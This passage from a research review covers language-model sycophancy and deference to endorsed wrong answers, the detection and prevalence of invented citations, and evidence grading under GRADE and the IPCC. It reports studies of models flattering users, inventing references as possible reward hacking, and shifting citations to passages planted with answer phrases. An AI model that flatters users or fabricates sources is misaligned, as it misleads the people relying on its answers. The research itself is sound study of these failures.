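In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, deference to sources is clearly separate from agreement with users. In OLMo-3.1 the separation goes only one way, because removing the source direction reduced agreement with users as much as removing the user direction did. Another test supports the separation in all three models. Shifting the activations along the difference between source and user prompts, without changing the text, closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two behaviours. The other two open models gave no clear evidence of a separation. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's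 general assistant persona affected deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, and in Gemma-4 the fitted direction did not reliably control the answers.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, seem to find the opposite. They tested four kinds of misleading cue in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. In three models, the same eight attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) caused most of the answer reversals. Resetting those heads undid 69% to 92% of the reversals.

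The findings are compatible if models have a shared mechanism that registers an endorsement and a smaller part that registers who made it. Consistent with this, the source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Kumar and Chopra propose this explanation but have not isolated the shared part. Gupta and colleagues did not test a verified source, and the heads they found contributed only modestly to free-form answers.

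Separate mechanisms would limit what training against flattery can achieve. A model trained to stop agreeing with users' mistakes could still accept a false claim from a web page that describes itself as verified. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 already behave this way, barely responding to the expert user but often following the source.

No one in these studies trained a model against flattery and then measured its deference to sources. The closest test used a standard method of adjusting activations to reduce agreement with users. The method lowered deference to wrong sources by 3 to 17 points but agreement with wrong users by less than 3, so it was too weak to show what effective training would do. For now, developers need to test for both flattery and deference to sources. They also need to check that training does not make models more suggestible, because Gupta and colleagues found that a final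 stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

### Speaker, certainty, argument and position

The source's note and the user's claim differed in confidence as well as speaker, since the note stated the answer flatly and the user was only "pretty sure". *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) separated such features by changing one at a time in tests of a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. The main test used 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. Each note endorsed the wrong option the model was most likely to choose, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for a random wrong option.

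When the note came from a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant, errors rose by about 10 percentage points, or about 25 if the note also contained a false argument. Which of the two authorities gave the advice made less than two points' difference. A flat statement caused 16 points more errors than one hedged with words like "I think" and "probably", or 27 points more with an argument. Confident wording therefore influenced this model at least as much as attributing the note to a professor.

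The note's position also mattered, but the direction of the effect depended on whether the note gave an argument. A bare claim caused errors on 21.7% of questions when it came after the answer options and on 10.9% when it came before the question, in the system message. A note with a false argument showed the reverse pattern, causing errors on 40.4% of questions after the options and 67.2% before the question. Moving a note from the system message to the start of the user's message, so that it still came before the question, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points. Studies that compare system messages with user messages may therefore have been measuring the effect of position.

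Ni also tested showing the model its earlier answer before giving it advice, using 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time. A wrong claim with no argument made the model abandon 27.6% of its correct answers when the prompt left out its earlier answer, but only 1.9% when the prompt included its earlier reasoning and answer. When the wrong claim came with a false argument, the model abandoned 40.2% and 20.5%, respectively.

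The same text gave similar protection when the prompt attributed it to another participant, so the protection doesn't depend much on the answer being the model's own. The text also made errors harder to correct. A bare correct claim fixed 80.2% of the model's wrong answers when no earlier answer was in view, but only 23.3% when the earlier reasoning was there. Showing a model its earlier work makes both right and wrong answers harder to change, which is useful only if the work is usually right. A correct claim with a true explanation still fixed 71.4% of the errors.

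Some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 disputed 11.2% of the official answers when it checked 827 candidate questions. When Ni used only the undisputed questions, the main results kept their direction, but an earlier answer gave less protection.

### Why stated expertise sometimes hardly matters

Other experiments found that claiming expertise had almost no effect. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions. The models' accuracy differed by at most 0.02 whether users described themselves as experts in the subject, experts in a different subject or not experts. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had users claim beginner, intermediate or advanced knowledge. In each of seven small models, the claimed level changed the rate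 of agreement with the user's wrong answer by at most 4.4 percentage points.

Differences between models can't fully explain why the results conflict. Llama-3.1-8B barely responded to users' claimed expertise in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but a physician's wrong hint cut its accuracy to 15% in the study by Joswin and colleagues. Subject matter doesn't explain the conflict either. The studies by Seo and colleagues and by Kumar and Chopra both relied heavily on trivia, yet only the "verified source" had a large effect.

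Wording is a better explanation, because changing the credential often means changing the sentence too. It can't explain the gradient that Mammen and colleagues found, since they used the same sentence at every rank, but it may explain part of the gap in influence between sources and users. To check this, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same quoted claim once to a verified expert source and once to the user. The source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 points in the three models tested. However, only the source had a credential in this version, so the test doesn't measure how much influence a user with an equally good credential would have.

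Models seem to discount what users say about themselves but give weight to reports of what other people think, which would explain most of the results. Seo and colleagues found both effects in the same models. Users' own claims of expertise made almost no difference, but accuracy fell by 0.16 when a user attributed a wrong answer to an expert. The distinction isn't very sensible, because a user can invent an outside expert as easily as a degree.

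In a result that does not fit the others, Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with "I believe" more often than with "they believe", by 13.6 points on average. Their prompts put the opinion before the question, while most of the other experiments put the endorsement after it. Position might explain why the results differ, but nobody has varied position and grammatical person together.

The largest effect that Seo and colleagues measured came from changing "I think" to "we think" in the user's message, not from credentials. The change made the opinion seem to belong to the model as well. When the opinion was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.28, which was 0.29 below the score with no opinion. The models may have treated the message as an instruction to continue the user's text rather than as a question about what was true.

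### Context against memory

When a prompt endorses a wrong answer, the model's context (the text in its prompt) conflicts with its memory (what it learned in training). *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studied this conflict using false claims about familiar things, such as that grass is purple. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90% of the time when the prompt stated the claim as definite, but only 14% of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour.

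A speaker's own confidence had much less effect. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed Qwen's behaviour by only about one percentage point, whereas Seo and colleagues found stated confidence to be one of the three strongest influences. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement, because the Qwen models in Seo's study were less sensitive to framing than the Llama 3 and Mistral models. But Ni's model, a larger and newer Qwen, responded strongly to a hedge.

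Shih and colleagues then tested whether a model's internal representation of authority affects whether it answers from context or memory. They found a direction in the activations that separates confident presentations from doubtful ones. They then took pairs of prompts that made the same claim with high and low authority, and swapped the two prompts' positions along that direction. The swap reduced the difference in behaviour by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

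If the direction carried the whole effect, these percentages would be 200%, because the swap would make the high-authority prompt behave like the low-authority one and vice versa, reversing the difference between them. The measured swaps therefore reproduced about 15% to 34% of the full effect, which shows that the models use this information but leaves most of the effect unexplained.

A model can also represent authority without using it much. In tests with one set of questions about states and another about countries, a direction in the model's activations learned from one set distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other. But changing the activations along that direction at any single layer shifted the model's choices by less than four points.

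### When is it rational to defer?

Most of these experiments focus on questions that the model answered correctly and an endorser got wrong, so every switch to the endorsed answer counts as an error. The model can't tell that it is in such a test, and in ordinary use it often doesn't know the answer. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models on difficult multiple-choice questions in five languages. The models answered 49.9% of questions correctly when the prompt included an irrelevant extra sentence, 84.9% when a subject expert endorsed the correct option, and 30.0% when the expert endorsed a wrong one.

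These figures show how reliable an expert must be for the models' deference to pay. If the expert is right in a share q of cases, the models' accuracy is

0.849q + 0.300(1 − q),

which is above 0.499 when q is more than about 0.36. On average, the four models would therefore gain from deferring to an expert who was right only four times in ten. The same calculation for the DeepSeek model gives a threshold of about 0.48 for physicians. Most experts answering questions in their own field should do better than that, as long as the prompt reports them honestly. Someone who wanted to deceive the model could attribute a wrong answer to an expert every time, which would make q zero.

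How far an expert's answer moves a rational model should also depend on the model's initial confidence. Suppose the model gives 60% to one of four options and divides the rest evenly among the others. An expert who is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, then chooses a different option. The likelihood-ratio rule raises the probability of the expert's option to about 81%, so the model should switch. If the model had started at 99%, the expert's option would reach only about 8%, and the model should keep its answer.

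Models meet this standard only in part. Seo and colleagues found that users' opinions had more influence on hard questions than on easy ones. Averaged across topics, correct opinions fixed 52.8% of the models' wrong answers, while wrong opinions changed 19.5% of their right answers to wrong ones. However, a model's initial confidence predicted which correct answers it would abandon less well than it should have. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the AUROC for this prediction was only 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

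Models differ even more in how they use information about a source's reliability. Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong answer to a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma-4-31B abandoned 1.3% of its correct answers for the source's answer when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude's share rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4's stayed between 7% and 10%. Qwen3-32B's stayed between 26% and 28%, so it gave a poor source as much weight as a good one. Gemma's response is the most sensible because it deferred more to sources described as more reliable, but it relied on a number that nobody had verified.

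Deference is hardest to defend when the model could check the answer itself. Gupta and colleagues report that when the open model Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of correct arithmetic answers it abandoned fell from 84% to 10%. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 92% to 64%. Reasoning lets a model redo a calculation, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

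### Attempts to reduce deference

Researchers have tried to reduce deference by changing a model's activations while it answers. Mammen and colleagues measured the average difference in activations between answers written in an expert's style and answers written in a beginner's style, with no titles in the text. When they subtracted this difference, models regained accuracy on medical questions where a physician had endorsed a wrong answer.

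Joswin and colleagues took the change in activations that a physician's hint caused on one question and added it back for the same question, which reproduced 63% to 82% of the reversals. Adding the average change across questions reproduced no more than 7%, which suggests that much of a hint's effect is specific to the question. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, where an average worked better, because Joswin and colleagues averaged the effect of a hint instead of a writing style and tested whether adding it caused errors, not whether removing it prevented them.

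Removing a direction associated with endorsements by sources also gave mixed results. When Kumar and Chopra did this on trivia questions, Qwen3.5's deference to wrong sources fell from 42.7% to 5.2%, but OLMo-3.1's fell only from 83.4% to 64.0%, and Gemma-4's barely changed. Directions they fitted on trivia also worked on questions about everyday physical tasks in four of the five models. But in experiments by Shih and colleagues, a direction learned from questions about colours had only about 15% of the effect of one learned from questions about materials when they tested both on the materials questions.

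Kumar and Chopra found no loss of accuracy on general tests, but those tests were so small that they could have missed a drop of 6 to 14 points. They also did not check whether the models still benefited from correct sources. Gupta and colleagues did check this for a different method, which reduces the attention a model gives to an endorsement. In Gemma-2-2b, reducing that attention to a tenth removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) similarly reports that, under a neutral prompt, an adjustment against excessive agreement reduced a model's agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%.

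A bare endorsement such as "A physician thinks the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so no method can separate correct endorsements from incorrect ones using that sentence alone. A system has to use other information, such as its own knowledge of the subject, the physician's reasons or a source it can open and read.

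## How can a false citation be recognised?

A citation can fail in four ways, which a reader can check in order. Does the cited work exist? Do the authors, title, date and other details match it? Does it support the claim it is cited for? Has the publisher withdrawn or corrected it? Software can run the first two checks by searching databases. The third requires reading the source, and most audits stop before it.

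### A failure at each check

A paper accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 cites "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments" by John Smith and Jane Doe. Ansari (2026) reports in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* that the journal volume named in the reference contains no such article, so the reference fails the first check.

An empty search result doesn't prove a work is invented, because databases often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports. Finding the title doesn't prove the work exists either, because the search could have found another false citation. Another invented reference in Ansari's collection, to a computer-vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had also appeared in an early version of a different research paper.

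The second check is whether the citation's details match a real paper. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who works on spotting fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the reference. Its title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, according to Naddaf and Quill in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. A working link doesn't prove that a citation is correct. In four of Ansari's 100 cases, the main fault was a valid identifier that led to a different paper.

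Many mismatches between a reference and the publisher's records are innocent. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 828 references in computing-education papers where the listed authors seemed to differ from those in the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants. Only 225 had errors in the author list that might point to fabrication, and most of those errors were missing names.

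The best example for the third check is in *FACTUM* (2026), a paper by Dassen, Kotula and colleagues about detecting false citations. Its introduction states that citations increase readers' trust and cites two sources, one of which is Shakespeare's *Sonnets*. *FACTUM* admits at the end that this citation was planted to see whether readers would notice. The *Sonnets* exist and are partly about trust, but they contain no evidence about citations.

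A source can pass these three checks and still fail the fourth. Retraction Watch's *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* revisits a report about codeine use and breastfeeding that *The Lancet* has retracted. An article could give every citation detail of that report correctly and describe its contents accurately, but its readers would still be relying on a retracted paper.

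### How common are invented references?

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the best-known audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Each reference had an identifier, a code that leads to the record of one publication. Their system fetched the record and compared it with the reference. If the two differed in more than formatting, the system searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as invented if none of them had it.

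CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in 2026 up to mid-February. Most of the affected papers had one or two invented references, but 246 had at least three.

About 91% of the references that the system classed as invented were in fact invented. Practical Neurology points out that the validation didn't measure what share of all invented references the system caught. The system also skipped nearly a quarter of the references because they had no usable identifier. Invented references are probably more common in that group, since a work that doesn't exist has no identifier. The audit can't determine why papers contain invented references, though some of the papers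 look like products of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many references were invented without judging each one individually. They searched databases for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Even real titles sometimes fail to match because of parsing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of titles without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, which they attribute to language models. For example, if 1.0% of titles had failed to match before and 1.4% failed now, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented.

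Their estimates for August 2025 were 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). Their data ended that month, so they assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. This method cancels out steady matching errors, but it would count a new source of ordinary mismatches as invented references. However, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates, which supports their explanation.

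Both audits cover PubMed Central, and they disagree by a factor of about twenty. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so the share of references was roughly

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%,

compared with 0.27% for Zhao and colleagues. Much of the gap probably comes from the references without identifiers, which Topaz and colleagues left out. Their figure is almost certainly too low, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be wrong in either direction.

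The measured rate of false citations also depends heavily on the definition used. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and, after people had checked the results, listed 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) also counts real works with substantially wrong author lists, and reports that roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference contained at least two "likely hallucinated" references.

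Whether a prompt asks for references affects how many a model invents. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, medicine and computing-related science to open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations made models invent more if they had been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, but made the three original base models, which had only learned to predict text, invent fewer. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. This could be because training rewarded answers that look well sourced, or because it taught the models to do as they are told, which includes supplying a reference when someone asks for one.

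### How 17.0% became 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any publication. A reader's question about how that figure fitted the paper's other figures prompted a re-audit. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which replaced the first paper in November, puts the share of invented references in the same 50 papers at 0.14%.

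The first audit had extracted citations from PDF files, and the extraction often lost the spaces between words. When the space after a DOI (a common type of identifier) disappeared, the program read the DOI and the text after it as one code. That code didn't work, so the program recorded a broken link, which İlter took for an invented identifier. Of the 154 citations in this group, 116 had extra text attached to the end of the DOI, and 33 had an identifier that was cut short.

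Altogether, the program had labelled 939 of 5,514 citations as "phantoms". İlter matched 731 of them to entries in the papers' reference lists, and all of those entries were real works. The other 208 matched no entry and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines. The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. The first audit therefore found none of the invented works.

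For the re-audit, İlter read the reference lists from the files in which the authors had typed their papers. This gave 9,281 references. A program looked up each identifier and then, if necessary, the title. It recorded "not found" separately from "not checked", so that a database that failed to respond never counted as evidence against a reference. The program confirmed 8,645 references. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful ones with help from an AI assistant and classed 13 as invented. Leaving out web pages, software and entries that nobody could check, the rate was

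13 / 9,012 ≈ 0.14%.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.08% to 0.25%, but it treats the references as independent. Eleven of the 13 came from two papers, so the real uncertainty is larger, and another 50 surveys could easily give quite a different rate. No second person checked the verdicts. Even so, no plausible error of this kind would bring the rate close to 17%.

Nine of the 13 were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into a work that doesn't exist. One cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching for information across languages. The name and the conference are right, so a reader who half remembers the paper might see nothing wrong.

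Two of the nine references had the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted. The reference to Self-Refine, a well-known paper by Madaan and colleagues, had an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. The reference to CodeMixBench had two extra authors, an altered title and the wrong conference. Either link leads to a real paper with a similar title, so looking up the identifier gives false reassurance.

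Searching by title didn't work well either. The program had filed eight of the 13 invented references under "partial match" because their titles resembled real ones. Comparing authors should expose a chimeric reference, but only if the search first finds the real work behind it. The comparison flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries.

In Ansari's collection, by contrast, 66 of 100 references were classed as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a reference counts as a mixture only if someone recognises the real work it came from. A heavily distorted reference can therefore be mistaken for a complete invention.

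İlter's correction is a serious warning about audits that extract references from PDFs and count every one they can't find as false. It doesn't overturn the estimate from Zhao and colleagues, who read most arXiv reference lists from authors' source files and subtracted the share of titles that had failed to match before language models were in wide use.

### What is a warning from a checking tool worth?

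Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33 and none in the other 71. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a warning, which is the rate at which a tool flags problem references divided by the rate at which it flags sound ones.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio |
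|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |

A warning from any of four tools was about equally strong evidence of a problem reference, although the tools' figures in the first two columns differ widely. HalluCiteChecker simply flagged fewer references, both problem and sound. HalRef's warnings were uninformative in this test because it flagged sound references as often as problem ones. This may be because it is designed for papers in the layout of one family of conferences.

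A likelihood ratio of about 2 is of little use when invented references are rare. Suppose RefChecker examines 100,000 references, of which 0.14% are invented, as in İlter's re-audit. It catches 32/33 of the 140 invented ones, or about 136. It also flags 36/71 of the 99,860 sound ones, or about 50,600. The share of warnings that are right is

136 / (136 + 50,600) ≈ 0.27%,

or about one in 370. In the test itself, 32 of RefChecker's 68 warnings were right, because almost a third of the references had something wrong with them.

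The calculation shows how much the base rate matters, but it is a poor estimate of how RefChecker performs in ordinary use. The 104 references came from only three documents, and one of them contained 26 of the 33 problem references. If a tool misread the layout of one reference list, it could wrongly flag dozens of entries. Badalova and Mayr's problem references also included real works with a wrong DOI or publication status, whereas the 0.14% figure includes only invented references.

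RefChecker's other results suggest that it raises far fewer false alarms when it uses a stricter definition. Russinovich and colleagues, who built the tool, usually flagged less than 1% of references in conference papers as likely inventions. If their procedure had wrongly flagged half of all sound references, they would have flagged about 50%. If it wrongly flagged 1% of sound references, about one warning in eight would be correct at İlter's rate of invented references. That is accurate enough to list references for a person to check, but not to reject a paper automatically.

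In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used a program to flag references whose titles matched nothing in several databases, then checked all 2,950 papers with flagged references by hand. Only 5.45% of the papers with a single flag contained an invented reference, compared with 60.7% of those with four flags. Several flags in one paper are therefore much stronger evidence of an invented reference than one flag, unless they share a cause, as in İlter's first audit, where lost spaces produced hundreds of flags.

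### Does the source support the sentence?

A system that checks whether citations support their claims first splits a text into claims and finds the passage each one cites. It then tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A small model trained for such comparisons can do this, and so can a large model. "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice" doesn't entail "the drug prevents strokes in people", so a citation that uses the first to support the second should fail the check.

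Even a perfect check that a source supports a claim doesn't show whether the source is right. The fake bixonimania trial, for example, supports the sentence in *Cureus* that cites it. A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't support it. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a correct statement that a drug's standard dose is 100 mg, citing a document that gives the dose as 10 mg.

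Dassen and colleagues had two small Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents, and used a larger Llama model to judge whether each cited document supported its sentence. To find out how far they could trust the judge, they compared it with two people on 100 citations. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 86% of cases and chance would produce 56%, for example, κ = 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68. The model's average agreement with the people was 0.68, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.71. On this task, then, the judge was nearly as consistent with people as they were with each other, though 100 cases is a small sample.

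This judge rated 107 of the 572 citations from the larger writing model (19%) as unsupported, and 93 of the 301 from the smaller one (31%). Both models date from 2024, so current systems may well do better.

Dassen and colleagues also tried to detect unsupported citations from the writing model's activations, without rereading the source. Their detector measures, among other things, how much the model draws on the documents and how much on its memory when it writes a citation number. For the larger model, the best version caught 69% of the unsupported citations, but only a third of its warnings were right, compared with 19% for flagging citations at random. *Revisiting FACTUM* largely reproduced the results on Llama and found slightly lower scores on a model from another family.

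Reading the source is the better method at present, although it takes more work. It is easier when the model has to point to a passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models in its basic set-up named the right document but gave no supporting passage about 13% of the time on one set of biomedical questions. This didn't happen in the set-ups with stricter citation rules.

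### Citations added after the answer

A system can write its citations along with the answer or attach them once the answer is finished. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) treats these as the two basic designs. The second can be mechanical. For example, the fact-checking system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) uses fixed rules to repair malformed and missing citations in a finished article. This raises its score on an automatic test, but the paper acknowledges that the step doesn't check whether the evidence supports the sentence.

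Even a model that adds citations while writing may choose its answer first and then find a source that fits. Wallat, de Rijke and Anand (2025) call a citation faithful if the model relied on the cited document. A citation can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model may have learned in training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and then cite a retrieved page that states the same fact. The page supports the sentence, but the model did not use the page to write it.

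Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations change from one passage to another. They gave a model five passages and a question. In one example, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon. When asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

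The citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% of cases on a fourth set based on other web pages. Without the added words, it would never have moved, because the prompt would have been identical and the model always chose its most probable next word. Three search agents trained from the same model did about as badly, which makes sense because they were rewarded for correct answers regardless of what they cited.

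The test may overstate the fault a little, because the added words sometimes give the altered passage part of the answer. But a careful reader would still have chosen the passage about Ledger. The result also suggests that someone could attract citations by publishing a page containing the phrases a model is likely to use in its answer.

The results of *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) are consistent with this. To find which parts of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, determine whether it cites a document, van Dort and Heuss swapped activations between prompts with a relevant document and prompts with an irrelevant one. An important early step was matching a name in the question, such as "Uganda", with the same name in the document. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Dassen and colleagues add that the components that store learned facts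 contributed more when citations were correct. They think these facts help confirm what is in the documents, but the same pattern could appear if models cite best when they have already learned the answer.

A citation is faithful if the model based its answer on the cited source. Faithfulness matters most to readers who trust the citation without opening it. A model that settles on its answer first can often find a passage with similar words even when the answer is false, so the citation is weaker evidence that the answer is true (its likelihood ratio is closer to 1). A reader who opens the source and finds that it supports the sentence has the evidence, however the model came to write it.

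### Retracted sources

An ordinary reference checker will not flag a retracted paper, since the paper exists and its details match. İlter's re-audit, for example, had no category for retractions, so a correctly cited retracted paper would have counted as verified. Adding a check for retractions is simple in principle. Publishers mark retracted articles on their websites, and the Retraction Watch Database lists them, so a program with the right identifier can look up a paper's status.

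A language model can't tell from memory whether a paper has been retracted since the model was trained. If its training text included the *Cureus* article on dark circles before the journal retracted it, the sentence about bixonimania appeared there as part of a peer-reviewed paper, and the retraction did not change the model. Retrieval helps if the system opens the publisher's current page, which shows the retraction, but it may instead find an old copy or another article that repeats the claim without mentioning the retraction. This single case doesn't show how often models rely on retracted papers without a warning.

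Topaz and colleagues recommend that indexing services add integrity information to a paper's record, so that warnings appear with the reference. This would help only after a publisher had acted. At the time of the team's audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with invented references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The absence of a retraction is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound.

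A retraction doesn't prove that everything in a paper is false. It is usually an undercutting defeater, which means it removes support for the paper's claims, and how much it removes depends on the reason for the retraction. If the data were invented, the findings have no support, but the *Cureus* article's observations of 250 patients don't obviously depend on its reference to a fictitious disease. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks it depends on how much the results rely on that reference. If journals adopted the stricter rule, readers could infer more from a retraction about how carefully the authors had worked and less about whether their findings were wrong, so a system would have to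 read the retraction notice as well as look up the paper's status.

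## Can a system tell settled findings from unsettled ones?

A reference can pass every citation check and still be weak evidence. For example, an article may accurately cite a study to support the claim that a supplement prevents colds, but if the study had only 24 people and no control group, the question is still far from settled. To judge whether a finding is settled, a reader has to ask how good the studies are, how many there are and whether they agree. Researchers in medicine and climate science have written rules for answering these questions, and the same rules can be used to assess how well language models answer them.

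### How medicine grades evidence

Many medical organisations use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain the evidence is about a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as a drug's effect on the risk of stroke. All the studies of that effect together get a single rating of high, moderate, low or very low (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024, *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*). Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Other studies normally start at low, because patients who choose a drug may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health.

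Graders then look for five reasons to lower the rating:

- risk of bias, meaning faults in how researchers ran or analysed the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nothing explains why
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question
- imprecision, when there are too few data to narrow down the size of the effect
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear in print

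*Core GRADE 4* (2025) advises graders to suspect the last of these when all the evidence comes from small, industry-funded studies. Graders can also raise the rating of well-conducted non-randomised studies if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller than it is.

Suppose four well-run randomised trials find that a drug prevents 8 strokes per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 14. A guideline panel thinks the drug is worth taking only if it prevents at least 5. The evidence starts at high certainty. Because the interval extends below 5, the panel lowers the rating one level for imprecision, following the rule in *Core GRADE 2* (2025). All the patients were over 70, but the panel is writing advice for people in their fifties, so it lowers the rating another level for indirectness, to low certainty.

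*Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out standard wording for each level of certainty. With high certainty, a treatment "reduces" a risk; with moderate certainty, it "probably" does; and with low certainty, it "may". With very low certainty, the effects are "very uncertain". The panel should therefore write that the drug may reduce the risk of stroke by a worthwhile amount in people in their fifties.

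The rating depends on the claim as well as the studies. If the panel asked only whether the drug prevents any strokes in people over 70, the same four trials would keep their high rating, because the whole interval is above zero and the patients match the question.

GRADE also has a procedure for the earlier example of a drug that seems to work only in patients under fifty. According to *Core GRADE 3* (2025), graders should check whether researchers had predicted such a difference and whether it appears within trials or only between them. If the difference is credible, they rate the evidence for each age group separately; otherwise, they assess the inconsistency across all the studies together.

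### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses one scale for confidence in a finding and another for the probability of an outcome. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors use these two ratings to judge their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

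The stroke drug shows why two scales are useful. If we treat the confidence interval as a bell curve of probabilities for the true effect, there is about an 84% chance that the drug prevents at least 5 strokes per 1,000 patients over 70, which is "likely" on the IPCC scale. The 84% doesn't apply to people in their fifties, because no trial included them. Assessors would have to judge how well the results carry over to that group, and they might reasonably give only "medium confidence" and no probability.

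Slides from a 2025 talk by Skea, which ENSSER (2025) published, include an IPCC finding given with a confidence level and another given with a probability. The first, held with high confidence, is that progress in aligning financial flows with the Paris Agreement remains slow. It would be hard to attach a probability to that, since "slow" has no exact definition. The second is that the 2030 emissions implied by countries' pledges before the 2021 climate conference would make it "likely" that warming exceeds 1.5°C this century, which is a measurable outcome. The guidance lets authors leave out the confidence level beside a probability if their confidence is high or very high.

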